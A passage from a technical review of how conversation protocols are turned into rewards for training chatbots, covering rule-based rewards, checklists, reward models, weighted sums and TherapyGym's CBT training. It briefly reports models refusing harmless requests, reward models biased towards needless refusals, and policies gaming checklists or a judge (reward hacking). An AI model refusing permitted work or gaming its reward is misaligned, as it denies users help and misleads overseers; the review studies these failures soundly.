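F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, or twice their product divided by their sum. A low value in either column lowers F1.

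The model trained on rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety labels, but this gap somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules. The model with no safety data scored 95.8, and each score has a standard error of about one point, so the rules' lead over that model could be chance. Only 70 of the prompts in this test called for a firm refusal. The difference between the rule-trained model and the one without safety data was much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users. An automatic check based on the propositions found that the rule-trained model avoided disallowed content 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. Two separate safety classifiers showed the same pattern.

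The model trained on human labels was still the safest of the three, reaching 99.8% on those prompts. F1 gives needless refusals and harmful answers equal weight, so developers who worry more about harmful answers could reasonably prefer the human labels.

The rules also corrected other reward models. When the team added them to the overcautious reward model used to train the human-labelled model, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a smaller policy. A developer with a working chatbot can therefore add rules for a new protocol and keep the existing reward model to score whatever they don't cover. Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to tasks like judging essay quality, which doesn't divide easily into true-or-false statements.

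### Rules against learned reward models

Mu and colleagues wrote one set of rules for all requests, whereas *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* uses a separate checklist for each instruction. To make the checklist, a language model reads several responses of varying quality to the instruction and lists the ways they could fail. Each item is a yes-or-no question with an importance from 0 to 100. A grader scores each item from 0 to 100. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the item's score is the average of the grader's result and the program's. The compliance rating is the average of the item scores, weighted by importance.

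The team used these ratings to label pairs of responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they had two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, label pairs for the same Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork labels | ArmoRM labels | Checklist labels |
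|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench: responses that meet every constraint | 71.4% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Arena-Hard: win rate | 51.3% | 55.1% | 50.8% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval: win rate | 33.5% | 44.8% | 37.6% | 36.2% |

The checklists did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. Skywork did better on the other two benchmarks, where a judge compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Checklists are better for getting a model to follow explicit instructions, which is what matters most for a protocol.

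The best evidence that the checklists help comes from a comparison with the same 72-billion-parameter grader working without them. Training on labels from its overall scores left the policy slightly worse than before on both instruction benchmarks, at 70.3% and 76.1%. In one example that shows why, the grader scored Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" and gave 100 to both a correct translation and garbage in several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave 95 to the correct one and 0 to the garbage, although the program that checked for Spanish passed both.

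The reward models were nevertheless better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. ArmoRM was right on 97% of reasoning pairs and 91% of safety pairs, while the checklists were right on 89% and 71%. So accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how useful a reward will be in training. The checklists' low safety score also means that a checklist drawn from the user's instruction can't replace safety rules, since a harmful request can produce a checklist for a harmful answer.

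In early versions of the method, policies trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To fix this, the team added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extracted their rules from preference labels. They gave a reasoning model 256 pairs of responses, told it which one was preferred, and asked it to explain why. The model then turned its explanations into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model answered yes or no for each rule, and the share of rules that a response satisfied became part of the reward:

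$$R_{\text{total}} = 10 \times (\text{share of rules satisfied}) - 7.5 + R_{\text{learned}} - \text{KL penalty}$$

Multiplying the fraction of rules satisfied by 10 and subtracting 7.5 puts the rule score on about the same scale as the learned reward model's score. A response that satisfies every rule gains 2.5, and one that satisfies three quarters of them gains nothing.

All the systems compared used the same learned reward model, so any difference should come from the rules. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for answer length, the model trained with rules won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4, while the best system without rules won 16.8%. On test prompts like those used in training, the difference was only about one percentage point (77.2% against 76.1%).

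Much of the gain came from letting the grader answer yes only if a response was concise as well as compliant, and from rescaling the rule score. A run with neither detail had a win rate of 14.5%, and a run missing just one had 16.5%, so both runs lost the whole advantage. The rules did more than limit length, though, because a system with an explicit length penalty reached only 16.2%. It seems fairer to credit the rules together with these two details than the rules alone.

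Wang and Xiong also tested how consistent the grader was by asking it the same questions 100 times with some randomness in its answers. On average, about one answer in six differed from the majority answer. They removed that randomness during training, which made the grader's answers consistent but not necessarily correct.

In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy learned from rubrics alone, with no learned reward model in the sum. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. One version of the reward adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divides by the total:

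$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The division makes scores comparable across questions with different numbers of criteria, and it would do the same across conversations to which only some of a protocol's rules apply.

A version without the formula did better. The grader received all the criteria and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. This version outperformed a grader with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on a set of difficult science questions. These gains are relative, and the baseline also used a grader, so they don't show that rubrics beat learned reward models. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

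### Training a reward model to predict the ratings

A reward model can fail to learn the rules its annotators were given. In OpenAI's comparison, the annotators for the human-labelled model worked from detailed guidelines, yet the first version of the model refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data included a refusal marked as bad. As a result, the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it gave needless refusals almost the same reward as helpful answers. These safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

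Mu and colleagues fixed the data by adding a bad refusal to every harmless request, and the 84.7% in the table was measured after this fix. The problem doesn't arise when a grader applies the rules during training, because the grader penalises each needless refusal as the policy writes it. A learned reward model, however, needs examples of every rule being followed and broken, in sensible proportions, before the policy's training starts.

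The simplest method is regression, in which the reward model learns to output the rating itself. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for using ratings directly in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because a comparison between two examples can't show how much better one is, or that both are bad. They sorted single examples into classes such as "bad" and "good" and used these ratings to train simulated robots. Ratings could beat comparisons, but finer scales didn't always help. Five or six classes worked best on one walking task, but adding classes made the results worse on another task with a four-legged robot.

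Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used regression for a rating that arrives late. They wanted to know whether the way adults reply to young children carries information about grammar. Their data were transcripts of real conversations, and they scored each adult reply automatically in several ways. One score, for structural alignment, measures how far the adult reuses the child's sentence structure:

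$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{pairs of adjacent word types found in both utterances}}{\text{pairs in whichever utterance has more}}$$

Suppose a child says "I want juice" and the adult replies "You want milk now". The child's pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun. The adult uses both and adds noun–adverb, so the score is 2/3.

The reward model saw only the child's utterance and had to predict the score of the reply that followed. Training minimised the squared error:

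$$\left(\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}\right)^2$$

Adults reply differently to similar utterances, so a reward model can't predict each reply's score exactly. Its average squared error is lowest when it predicts the average score of those replies. Regression therefore suits noisy ratings, since one odd reply has little effect among many others. Once trained, the reward model could score a small language model's new sentences without an adult present. Developers could train a reward model the same way on a chatbot's turns and users' replies.

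Whether the training helped depended on which score was used as the reward. In models that had first learned from a million words, the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical rose by about 8 percentage points with reward models for structural alignment, and by 5 points with a reward based on adults' requests for clarification, such as "what?". It fell by 9 points when the reward measured how close the adult's reply was in meaning, and by 4 when it measured how warm the reply was.

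Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for the worst result. Adults often repeat a child's ungrammatical sentence in correct form, so the reply is very close in meaning to the ungrammatical sentence. A reward model that predicts such replies well will reward mistakes. More data or a better model wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the rating. None of these rewards reliably improved the models on standard tests of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

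Another method turns the ratings into preference pairs, in which the response with the higher combined rating is the "chosen" one. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a pool of 100 safety rules. Most of the rules are irrelevant to any given pair, so a small model picks five that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. A grader scores both responses on those five rules, and each response's combined rating is the average of its scores.

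They trained a version of the Skywork reward model on only 1,000 such pairs. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in January 2025. The score was 93.9 with all 100 rules and 93.3 with five random rules.

The team also relabelled an existing set of human preference data. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on the new labels scored 93.7, compared with 91.2 for the one trained on the original human labels. Accuracy rose from 73% to 90% on questions that a model should decline to answer, but fell from 94% to 90% on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Safety rules mostly describe what to avoid, so the new labels may have biased the reward model towards refusals, as OpenAI's unbalanced data did.

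Choosing the rules with the largest differences could favour the least reliable ones, because a rule with an erratic grader will often show a large difference. The choice of rules also changes from pair to pair, so the labels can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can't happen with a fixed set of rules and fixed weights.

The third recipe needs no ratings, only transcripts that show which step of a protocol the speaker was carrying out. Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, worked with about 10,000 customer-service conversations in which agents had to follow company procedures. They split each conversation into one block per step. To make a pair for the step "verify the customer's identity", they used a block in which an agent did that as the winner and a block from another step, such as offering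 a promotional code, as the loser. They then trained a reward model, ComplianceScorer, on these pairs with the usual loss for preference labels.

The pairs are easy to produce in large numbers, but the losing block is usually a good example of a different step. The reward model therefore learns to recognise which step a block belongs to. No pair compares a careful identity check with a careless one, so training does little to teach the model the difference.

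The results fit that worry. Three annotators with access to the company's guidelines judged 100 outputs from each system, and the table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the replies | Annotators | ComplianceScorer |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Real human agents | 0.46 | 0.63 |

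ComplianceScorer rated the trained model slightly above the human agents, while the annotators rated it well below them. The annotators saw some improvement from training, so the reward was of some use. But ComplianceScorer's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' ratings, from 0.21 to 0.41 depending on the system. Harder pairs might have helped. OpenAI's deliberately flawed refusals provide that difficulty because they attempt the right kind of response but do it badly.

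### Three sessions and a weighted sum

Whichever route developers take, they usually have to combine several ratings into one number, and the arithmetic can defeat their intentions. Suppose they want a chatbot like A-CONECT, and they think that drawing out memories matters most. They might choose this reward:

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{recall ratio} + 0.3 \times \text{word ratio} + 0.2 \times \text{question ratio}$$

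In the table below, session A has the A-CONECT chatbot's average scores from Hong and colleagues' tests with simulated users. Session B has those of ChatGPT without instructions. Session C is invented.

| Session | Recall ratio | Word ratio | Question ratio | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.423 | 0.701 | 0.616 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.425 | 0.213 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.640 |

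If the rules run during training, A's reward is 0.545 and B's is 0.306. A reward model trained by regression would be trained to predict the same two numbers. If the developers turn the ratings into preference pairs instead, A is labeled "chosen" and B "rejected", and the size of the difference is lost, so the labels would be the same if A's rating were only 0.001 higher than B's.

A soft label keeps that information. Instead of recording that A won, it gives a probability that A is better:

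$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{T}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $T$ is a temperature that the developers choose. With $T = 0.1$, the difference of 0.239 becomes 2.39, and $q$ is about 0.92. With $T = 1$, $q$ would be 0.56, only slightly above 0.5, and with $T = 0.01$ it would be practically 1.

The reward model then minimises a loss that counts both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

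$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 2.39. With soft labels, the reward model therefore learns the original ratings multiplied by ten, plus a constant that has no effect. The temperature also affects later training, because rewards ten times as large need a KL penalty ten times as strong to constrain the policy equally. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. *RM-Distiller* (2026) describes a related approach in which the reward model learns from how much better one response is, not only from which one is better.

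In session C, the chatbot asks something in nine turns out of ten, and the user says a little more than the chatbot. But the user talks about the past in only a fifth of the turns, less than half of A's figure and lower even than B's. Session C still gets the highest rating, 0.64, and its soft label against A is 0.72. A policy trained on this reward would learn to behave more like the chatbot in C.

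The weight of 0.5 on recall was supposed to prevent this but doesn't, because a score's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. The recall ratio can't exceed 1, while the word ratio has no upper limit. C loses 0.11 to A on recall but gains 0.15 on the word ratio and 0.06 on questions. The same thing had happened less noticeably between A and B, where each of the three scores contributed about 0.08 to A's lead even though their weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

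A small change in the formula reverses the result, even with the same conversations and weights. If the program divides the user's word count by the total word count instead of the chatbot's, the word scores become 0.41 for A and 0.55 for C. The combined ratings are then 0.458 for A and 0.444 for C, so A wins narrowly. Two programmers could easily choose different formulas without realising that this changes which chatbot the training would produce.

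Another option is to multiply the scores. The reward in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* is the product of a score for an answer's format and a score for its correctness, so a correct answer with a format score of zero earns no reward. For the three sessions, raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives 0.53 for A, 0.46 for C and 0.30 for B. The drawback is that a single zero makes the whole reward zero. If a patient didn't feel like reminiscing, the chatbot would get no reward, however well it had behaved.

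A may not be the session that should get the highest reward. C comes closer to the I-CONECT protocol's word ratio of 2.33, and the trial couldn't show whether the memories or the talking did more good, so the weights are a guess. A better way to set them would be to have clinicians rank some sessions and fit the weights to their rankings, as Mu and colleagues did with their synthetic responses.

If the clinicians preferred A, the weight on recall would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.93, with the other two weights unchanged, for the original formula to agree with them. But recall also has the least reliable grader, and its score could be wrong by as much as 0.37. An error that large would shift the combined rating by 0.19 at a weight of 0.5, which is twice the gap between A and C, and by 0.34 at a weight of 0.93.

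## Training the language model on the reward

Developers can use a reward to send the user only the model's highest-scoring answer, without changing the model, or to change the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The model writes n answers to the same message, the rating rules or a reward model score them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Sparrow did this with eight candidates, and the Cantonese facilitator for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy does it with four.

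The benefit shrinks quickly as n grows. If scores rarely tie, the best of n answers scores higher, on average, than a share n/(n+1) of all the answers the model might write. That is 80% for four answers, 89% for eight and 94% for sixteen. The chosen answers also stay fairly close to the model's ordinary ones, because their KL divergence from the original model can't exceed

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

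which is 0.64 for four answers and 1.20 for eight. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

Selecting the best of eight answers can't reliably produce behavior the model rarely shows. If one answer in twenty invites the user to tell a story about the past, a batch of eight contains such an answer only 34% of the time. The developers also have to generate eight answers for every one they send. Whole sessions can't be selected this way, because a real user has each conversation only once. A session rule such as I-CONECT's 30% limit on the interviewer's words would therefore need a version that can score an unfinished conversation.

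### Changing the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its expectation from a second network that reads the conversation so far and predicts the reward. It also limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of answers. For each token, PPO maximises

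$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, where the developers choose $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1, the objective rises until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before and then stays flat. With an advantage of −1, it stops rising once the token is 0.8 times as likely as before. Many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started, so developers usually add a KL penalty to PPO.

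Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the others:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Suppose a chatbot has four sessions with the same simulated user. The mean reward is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87:

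| Session | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 1.60 |

Training makes the chatbot's words in D more likely and its words in A and B less likely. C has no direct effect.

This comparison suits conversation protocols because it accounts for differences between users. A quiet user lowers the word ratio in all four sessions, and subtracting the mean removes that effect.

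Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 would produce the same advantages as those in the table. If the grader's errors are larger than these differences, the policy still gets a full-size update, possibly in the wrong direction. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and don't change the policy.

### Sharing a session's score among its turns

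Many protocol items can be judged only over a whole session, but the model writes one turn at a time. Some turns in a good session are bad, and a single score at the end doesn't show which ones.

The simplest solution is to give every turn the session's advantage. Each word the chatbot wrote in session D would get 1.60, including the words of any clumsy turn. Such errors in credit tend to cancel out over many sessions, since clumsy turns are more common in poor sessions, but this takes more data as sessions get longer. If $T$ turns contribute independently and equally to the session's score, the correlation between one turn's quality and the score is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.45 for a session with five chatbot turns and 0.11 for one with 80.

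A language model can instead divide the score among the turns. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, tried this on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The team gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and one participant's rating, and told it to assign a positive, negative or zero value to each of the other speaker's utterances so that the values added up to the rating. They trained a small reward model to predict these values from the text, then used it to train a Llama 2 model with PPO. The team calls this method LLM-GELI.

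In a second version, o3-mini also read descriptions of the listener's facial expressions, gaze and voice, which could change its verdict. In one call, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The question looked neutral or mildly friendly from the text alone, but o3-mini gave it a negative value when it also read how the listener reacted.

Crowd workers then compared replies from the trained models, both on CANDOR and on SODA, a set of synthetic conversations that the team hadn't used in training. The table shows how often they picked each model as one they would talk to again:

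| How the model learned | CANDOR | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.3% | 5.3% |
| Statistical method that divides the score | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini divides the score, text only | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| o3-mini divides the score, with listener's reactions | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| Statistical method with a hand-designed rule for reactions | 23.3% | 6.3% |

The statistical method, which estimates each turn's share from the session ratings alone, made the model much worse. Using o3-mini helped on CANDOR, but the text-only version lost its advantage on SODA. The team trained each model only once, and the workers judged replies to existing conversations, so it isn't clear that a whole session with any of these models would go better.

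No crowd worker rated a model trained on an equal split, and Lee and colleagues compared the equal split with LLM-GELI only on automatic measures. They checked whether the predicted values for a session's turns added up to its rating. The squared error was 394 for the equal split and 25 for the text-only version of LLM-GELI. This test favours LLM-GELI, because o3-mini's prompt included the session's rating and an instruction to make the values add up to it. The test also doesn't show whether the right turns got the credit. For a closer check on that, they compared the rewards for turns that pleased the listener, judging by facial expression, with the rewards for other turns. The difference was close to zero for both, at 0.008 for the equal split and −0.001 for text-only LLM-GELI.

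The case for dividing the score with a language model is still weak. It makes most sense for long recorded conversations that developers can't repeat. When they can run several short sessions with the same simulated user, splitting the score equally is simpler and has worked. If a rule applies to a single turn, such as a rule to invite a story about the past, they can assign its rating directly to that turn.

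In *SimRPD*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by rewarding only single turns. They trained a recruitment chatbot with PPO, using a reward model trained on experts' comparisons of replies, plus a penalty for breaking rules such as the one against repeating questions. This gives the chatbot quick feedback, but the reward doesn't capture anything that shows only over a whole session.

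Rare rewards can also make training fail. In *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to help simulated customers find and book trains, hotels and restaurants. The model earned a reward only when it sent a correct request to the booking system, and the policy quickly collapsed. Neither spreading each reward back over earlier turns nor withholding rewards from badly formatted turns helped.

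Training worked once the team added a reward of 0.1 for every correctly formatted turn, alongside 1 for each correct request. The share of conversations in which the model made all the required requests rose from 34% to 45%. The bonus carries a risk, though, because the model gets as much reward for ten correctly formatted turns as for one correct request.

The team's own method, JOSH, reached 59% by comparing replies at the same point in a conversation. The model writes two replies to a simulated customer's message, and the customer answers both, creating two branches. When a branch reaches a goal, the search continues from there. Afterwards, the replies on the successful path count as good and their alternatives count as bad, unless they also reached a goal.

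The collapse is stronger evidence about that reward and set-up than about session scores in general. The team used one graphics card and very small batches, and most of the model's turns received no reward. Scores on a clinical rating scale also come at the end of the session, but they nearly always differ between a somewhat better session and a somewhat worse one.

### TherapyGym

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used that kind of scale to train a chatbot to provide cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The Stanford-led team used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing human therapists, as the protocol. The scale covers 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, asking the patient for feedback and assigning homework. A rater scores each skill from 0 to 6 for the whole session.

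The team first checked whether human raters agreed with each other. Two CBT practitioners rated 116 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, and both of them rated a fifth of the set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.72 for pacing, but only 0.35 for applying CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions. The team left the last two skills out of the reward.

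Leaving the two skills out of the reward was sensible, because training on marks that experts can't agree on would mostly reward noise. But it also meant that the reward covered the parts of the protocol that are easiest to rate and missed two skills that are central to CBT. The omission seems to have done no harm here, since Huang and colleagues report that the trained chatbot also improved on both skills.

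#### The judge and the reward

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the grader, which the team calls a judge. It read each full session along with a description of the marks and examples of each skill. Its ranking of sessions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' ranking, compared with about 0.61 between practitioners on the same nine skills. Overall, the judge agreed with practitioners almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its agreement was much weaker on agenda-setting, at 0.30.

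The judge also checked for four safety violations: giving advice about medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or severe difficulty coping with daily life. It caught 90% of violations on average, but its F1 score was only 0.55. F1 combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, so many of the alarms must have been false. Huang and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for these checks in a February draft, but high accuracy is easy to reach if violations are rare.

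The reward for a session was:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{s_i}{6} - 0.1\,v$$

Here $s_i$ is the mark for skill $i$, and $v$ is how many of the four kinds of violation occurred.

As printed, the formula gives safety little weight. One extra mark on one skill adds 0.17 to the reward, which more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a suicidal patient. But the program probably worked differently. The formula allows rewards of up to 9, whereas the team's plot of rewards during training stops at 0.7, and its caption calls them a weighted average. If the program divided the sum of the skill scores by nine, it would take 5.4 extra marks to offset a violation. The two versions could produce very different chatbots, so anyone copying the method should settle which one to use before training.

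#### Training and results

The simulated patients came from 106 profiles, each describing a patient's history, beliefs about themselves, ways of coping and current situation. The team used a program to expand these to 13,093 profiles. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, played the patients, and a Qwen3 model of the same size played the therapist. Each session had up to ten turns, five for each side.

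In each of 280 training steps, the therapist had four sessions with each of 16 patients. This adds up to nearly 18,000 sessions, though they used at most about a third of the profiles. GRPO compared the four sessions with the same patient to compute each session's advantage, then applied it to every word the therapist said in that session. The objective included PPO's clipping but no KL penalty.

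The two practitioners then rated 20 sessions from the chatbot before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The table shows skill scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of sessions with each violation:

| | Practitioners, before | Practitioners, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine skills | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
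| Assigning homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Failing to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Failing to address difficulty in daily life | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average of four violations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The February draft gave the practitioners' average skill scores as 0.10 before training and 0.60 after, a slightly larger improvement. Both practitioners are co-authors of the paper, but a clinician from outside the project also rated 20 of the sessions blind, giving averages of 0.19 and 0.69. Two language models not used in the reward also rated the trained chatbot higher. So the improvement on the scale is real, and not just a result of the chatbot learning what one judge scores highly.

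The safety results are less reassuring. According to the practitioners, the trained chatbot still failed to address a crisis in about one session in five. Before training, the practitioners and the judge found the same rate of violations, but afterwards the judge found fewer than the practitioners did. This gap could mean that training favoured violations the judge tends to miss, but 20 sessions are too few to be confident.

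The safety penalty was necessary because a chatbot can become much better at following a therapy protocol without becoming any safer. When the team trained a version without the penalty, its average skill score rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but the judge found an average violation rate of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the untrained chatbot and 0.13 for the version trained with the penalty. The version without the penalty also failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions.

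The team also tested whether therapy jargon could raise the judge's scores. In 320 sessions, they rewrote a few of the therapist's turns to include more CBT terms. The number of such terms more than tripled, but the average score fell only from 0.232 to 0.228. This makes the crudest form of reward hacking unlikely, but training could still produce subtler forms that the team didn't think of.

Developers might not need this training if they can afford a larger model. In a separate test with the same judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.78 on all 11 skills without it. For a small model, however, training worked better than the other methods the team tried, including automatically improving the prompt. The starting chatbot's instructions only told it to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise.

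#### What the scores leave open

No real patient took part in the training or the final tests, and nobody measured whether a patient got better. In real therapy, for example, homework helps if the patient does it during the following week. The simulated conversations end after ten turns, so a high mark for homework shows only that the chatbot assigned some.

The judge separated good from bad counselling by real clinicians. It scored 133 sessions that other people had already labelled by quality, giving the good ones an average of 0.41 and the bad ones 0.13. The trained chatbot scored 0.59, higher than the average for good human sessions. The most likely reason is that the human sessions came from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing transcripts, and counsellors using that style have less reason to set a CBT agenda or assign homework. The score measures how closely a session follows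 CBT, not how much it helps.

Huang and colleagues write that their external evaluation doesn't establish clinical effectiveness. Only a trial with patients could do that. They mention a trial of another chatbot, Therabot, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved.

### How far to trust simulated users

Simulated users make this kind of training possible. Few patients would agree to four sessions in a row with an untrained chatbot, and it would be wrong to expose people in crisis to one. But simulated users, like A-CONECT's simulated patients, may not react as real people would. This matters more in training than in testing, because a policy can learn to exploit the simulated users' habits.

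Some of these habits come from the prompt. TherapyGym's example prompt limits the patient to three sentences per reply. If developers trained a chatbot with such a patient on the I-CONECT word ratio, better listening could do little to make the patient talk more, so the chatbot would have to raise the ratio mainly by saying less itself.

In the February draft's check, a person read 40 conversations and picked the right patient profile out of ten every time, so the patients did stick to their profiles. The check didn't test whether they responded realistically to good and bad therapy, which is what matters for the reward.

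Cao and colleagues compared simulated recruitment conversations with real ones and found that prompting even a strong model wasn't enough to make the simulated job candidates realistic. They labelled what the candidate wanted at each turn, such as to get information or to end the conversation, and measured how far the simulated sequence of intentions differed from the real one. The KL divergence was 2.97 for prompted GPT-5.1 and 1.70 for a much smaller model they had trained to imitate candidates. The small model was also better at reproducing how conversations ended, with an F1 of 0.50 compared with 0.18. It was still far from perfect, and it did worse than GPT-5.1 on one measure, which was whether a whole conversation followed a route seen in real data.

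Changing the simulated user is an easy way to check whether an improvement depends on it. JOSH raised its Llama model's average reward with each of three simulated customers, but the size of the gain varied by more than a factor of two. The gain was 0.16 with the customer from training, 0.09 with one that followed real transcripts more closely, and 0.22 when GPT-4 Turbo played the customer.

The result was less stable in group counselling. In *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026) trained a facilitator for sessions with two simulated participants. Motivational interviewing tries to get people to voice their own reasons for changing a habit, which counsellors call change talk. Good facilitators draw out change talk more by reflecting back what people have said than by asking questions. The team used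 reinforcement learning only to choose the facilitator's next move, such as a reflection or a question, and a language model then put the move into words. This method has far fewer choices to learn than one that trains the language model on every word.

They repeated the experiment with four language models. The table shows the average number of each kind of utterance, before and after training:

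| Language model | Participants' change talk | Questions | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 → 0.63 | 3.82 → 4.87 | 0.12 → 3.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.38 → 16.23 | 0.65 → 5.05 | 0.05 → 0.67 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 4.37 → 4.90 | 5.38 → 2.75 | 4.07 → 5.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.93 → 5.90 | 4.90 → 5.68 | 3.30 → 4.23 |

Reflections increased with all four models. Change talk increased with three, though the rise was statistically significant only for Mistral 7B and Qwen. Questions also increased with three, which goes against good practice. Even before training, the amount of change talk differed more than twelvefold between models. A developer who tried only one model could have reported anything from great success with participants (Mistral 7B) to none (Llama).

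Simulated conversations can also prepare a model for real ones. In *A Principle-Driven Adaptive Policy for Group Cognitive Stimulation Dialogue*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write about 10,000 group sessions that followed the 18 principles of Cognitive Stimulation Therapy. They trained a small model first on these and then on transcripts from about 500 hours of real Cantonese sessions. The simulated sessions helped modestly. Only six older people and their relatives rated the model's replies, and they scored relevance at 4.15 out of 5 with the simulated sessions and 3.99 without them.

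The last stage of training used a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. Its reward combined similarity to a reference reply, variety of wording and correct formatting. None of these directly measures compliance with the 18 principles, and the team used several of the same metrics to evaluate the result. They also didn't test the model without this stage, so its contribution is unknown.

The recruitment chatbot is the best evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to real people. Cao and colleagues filtered their simulated conversations for realism before training on them, which reduced the average error rate in experts' reviews from 19.7% to 14.2%. They then tested the chatbot for a week on a recruitment platform with about 50,000 candidates. With the new chatbot, 4.4% of candidates gave their contact details, compared with 3.8% with the platform's existing one. If each chatbot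 served half the candidates, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated users. The company could also count the outcome within days, whereas similar evidence for a therapy chatbot would take months of follow-up.

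## Engagement as the reward

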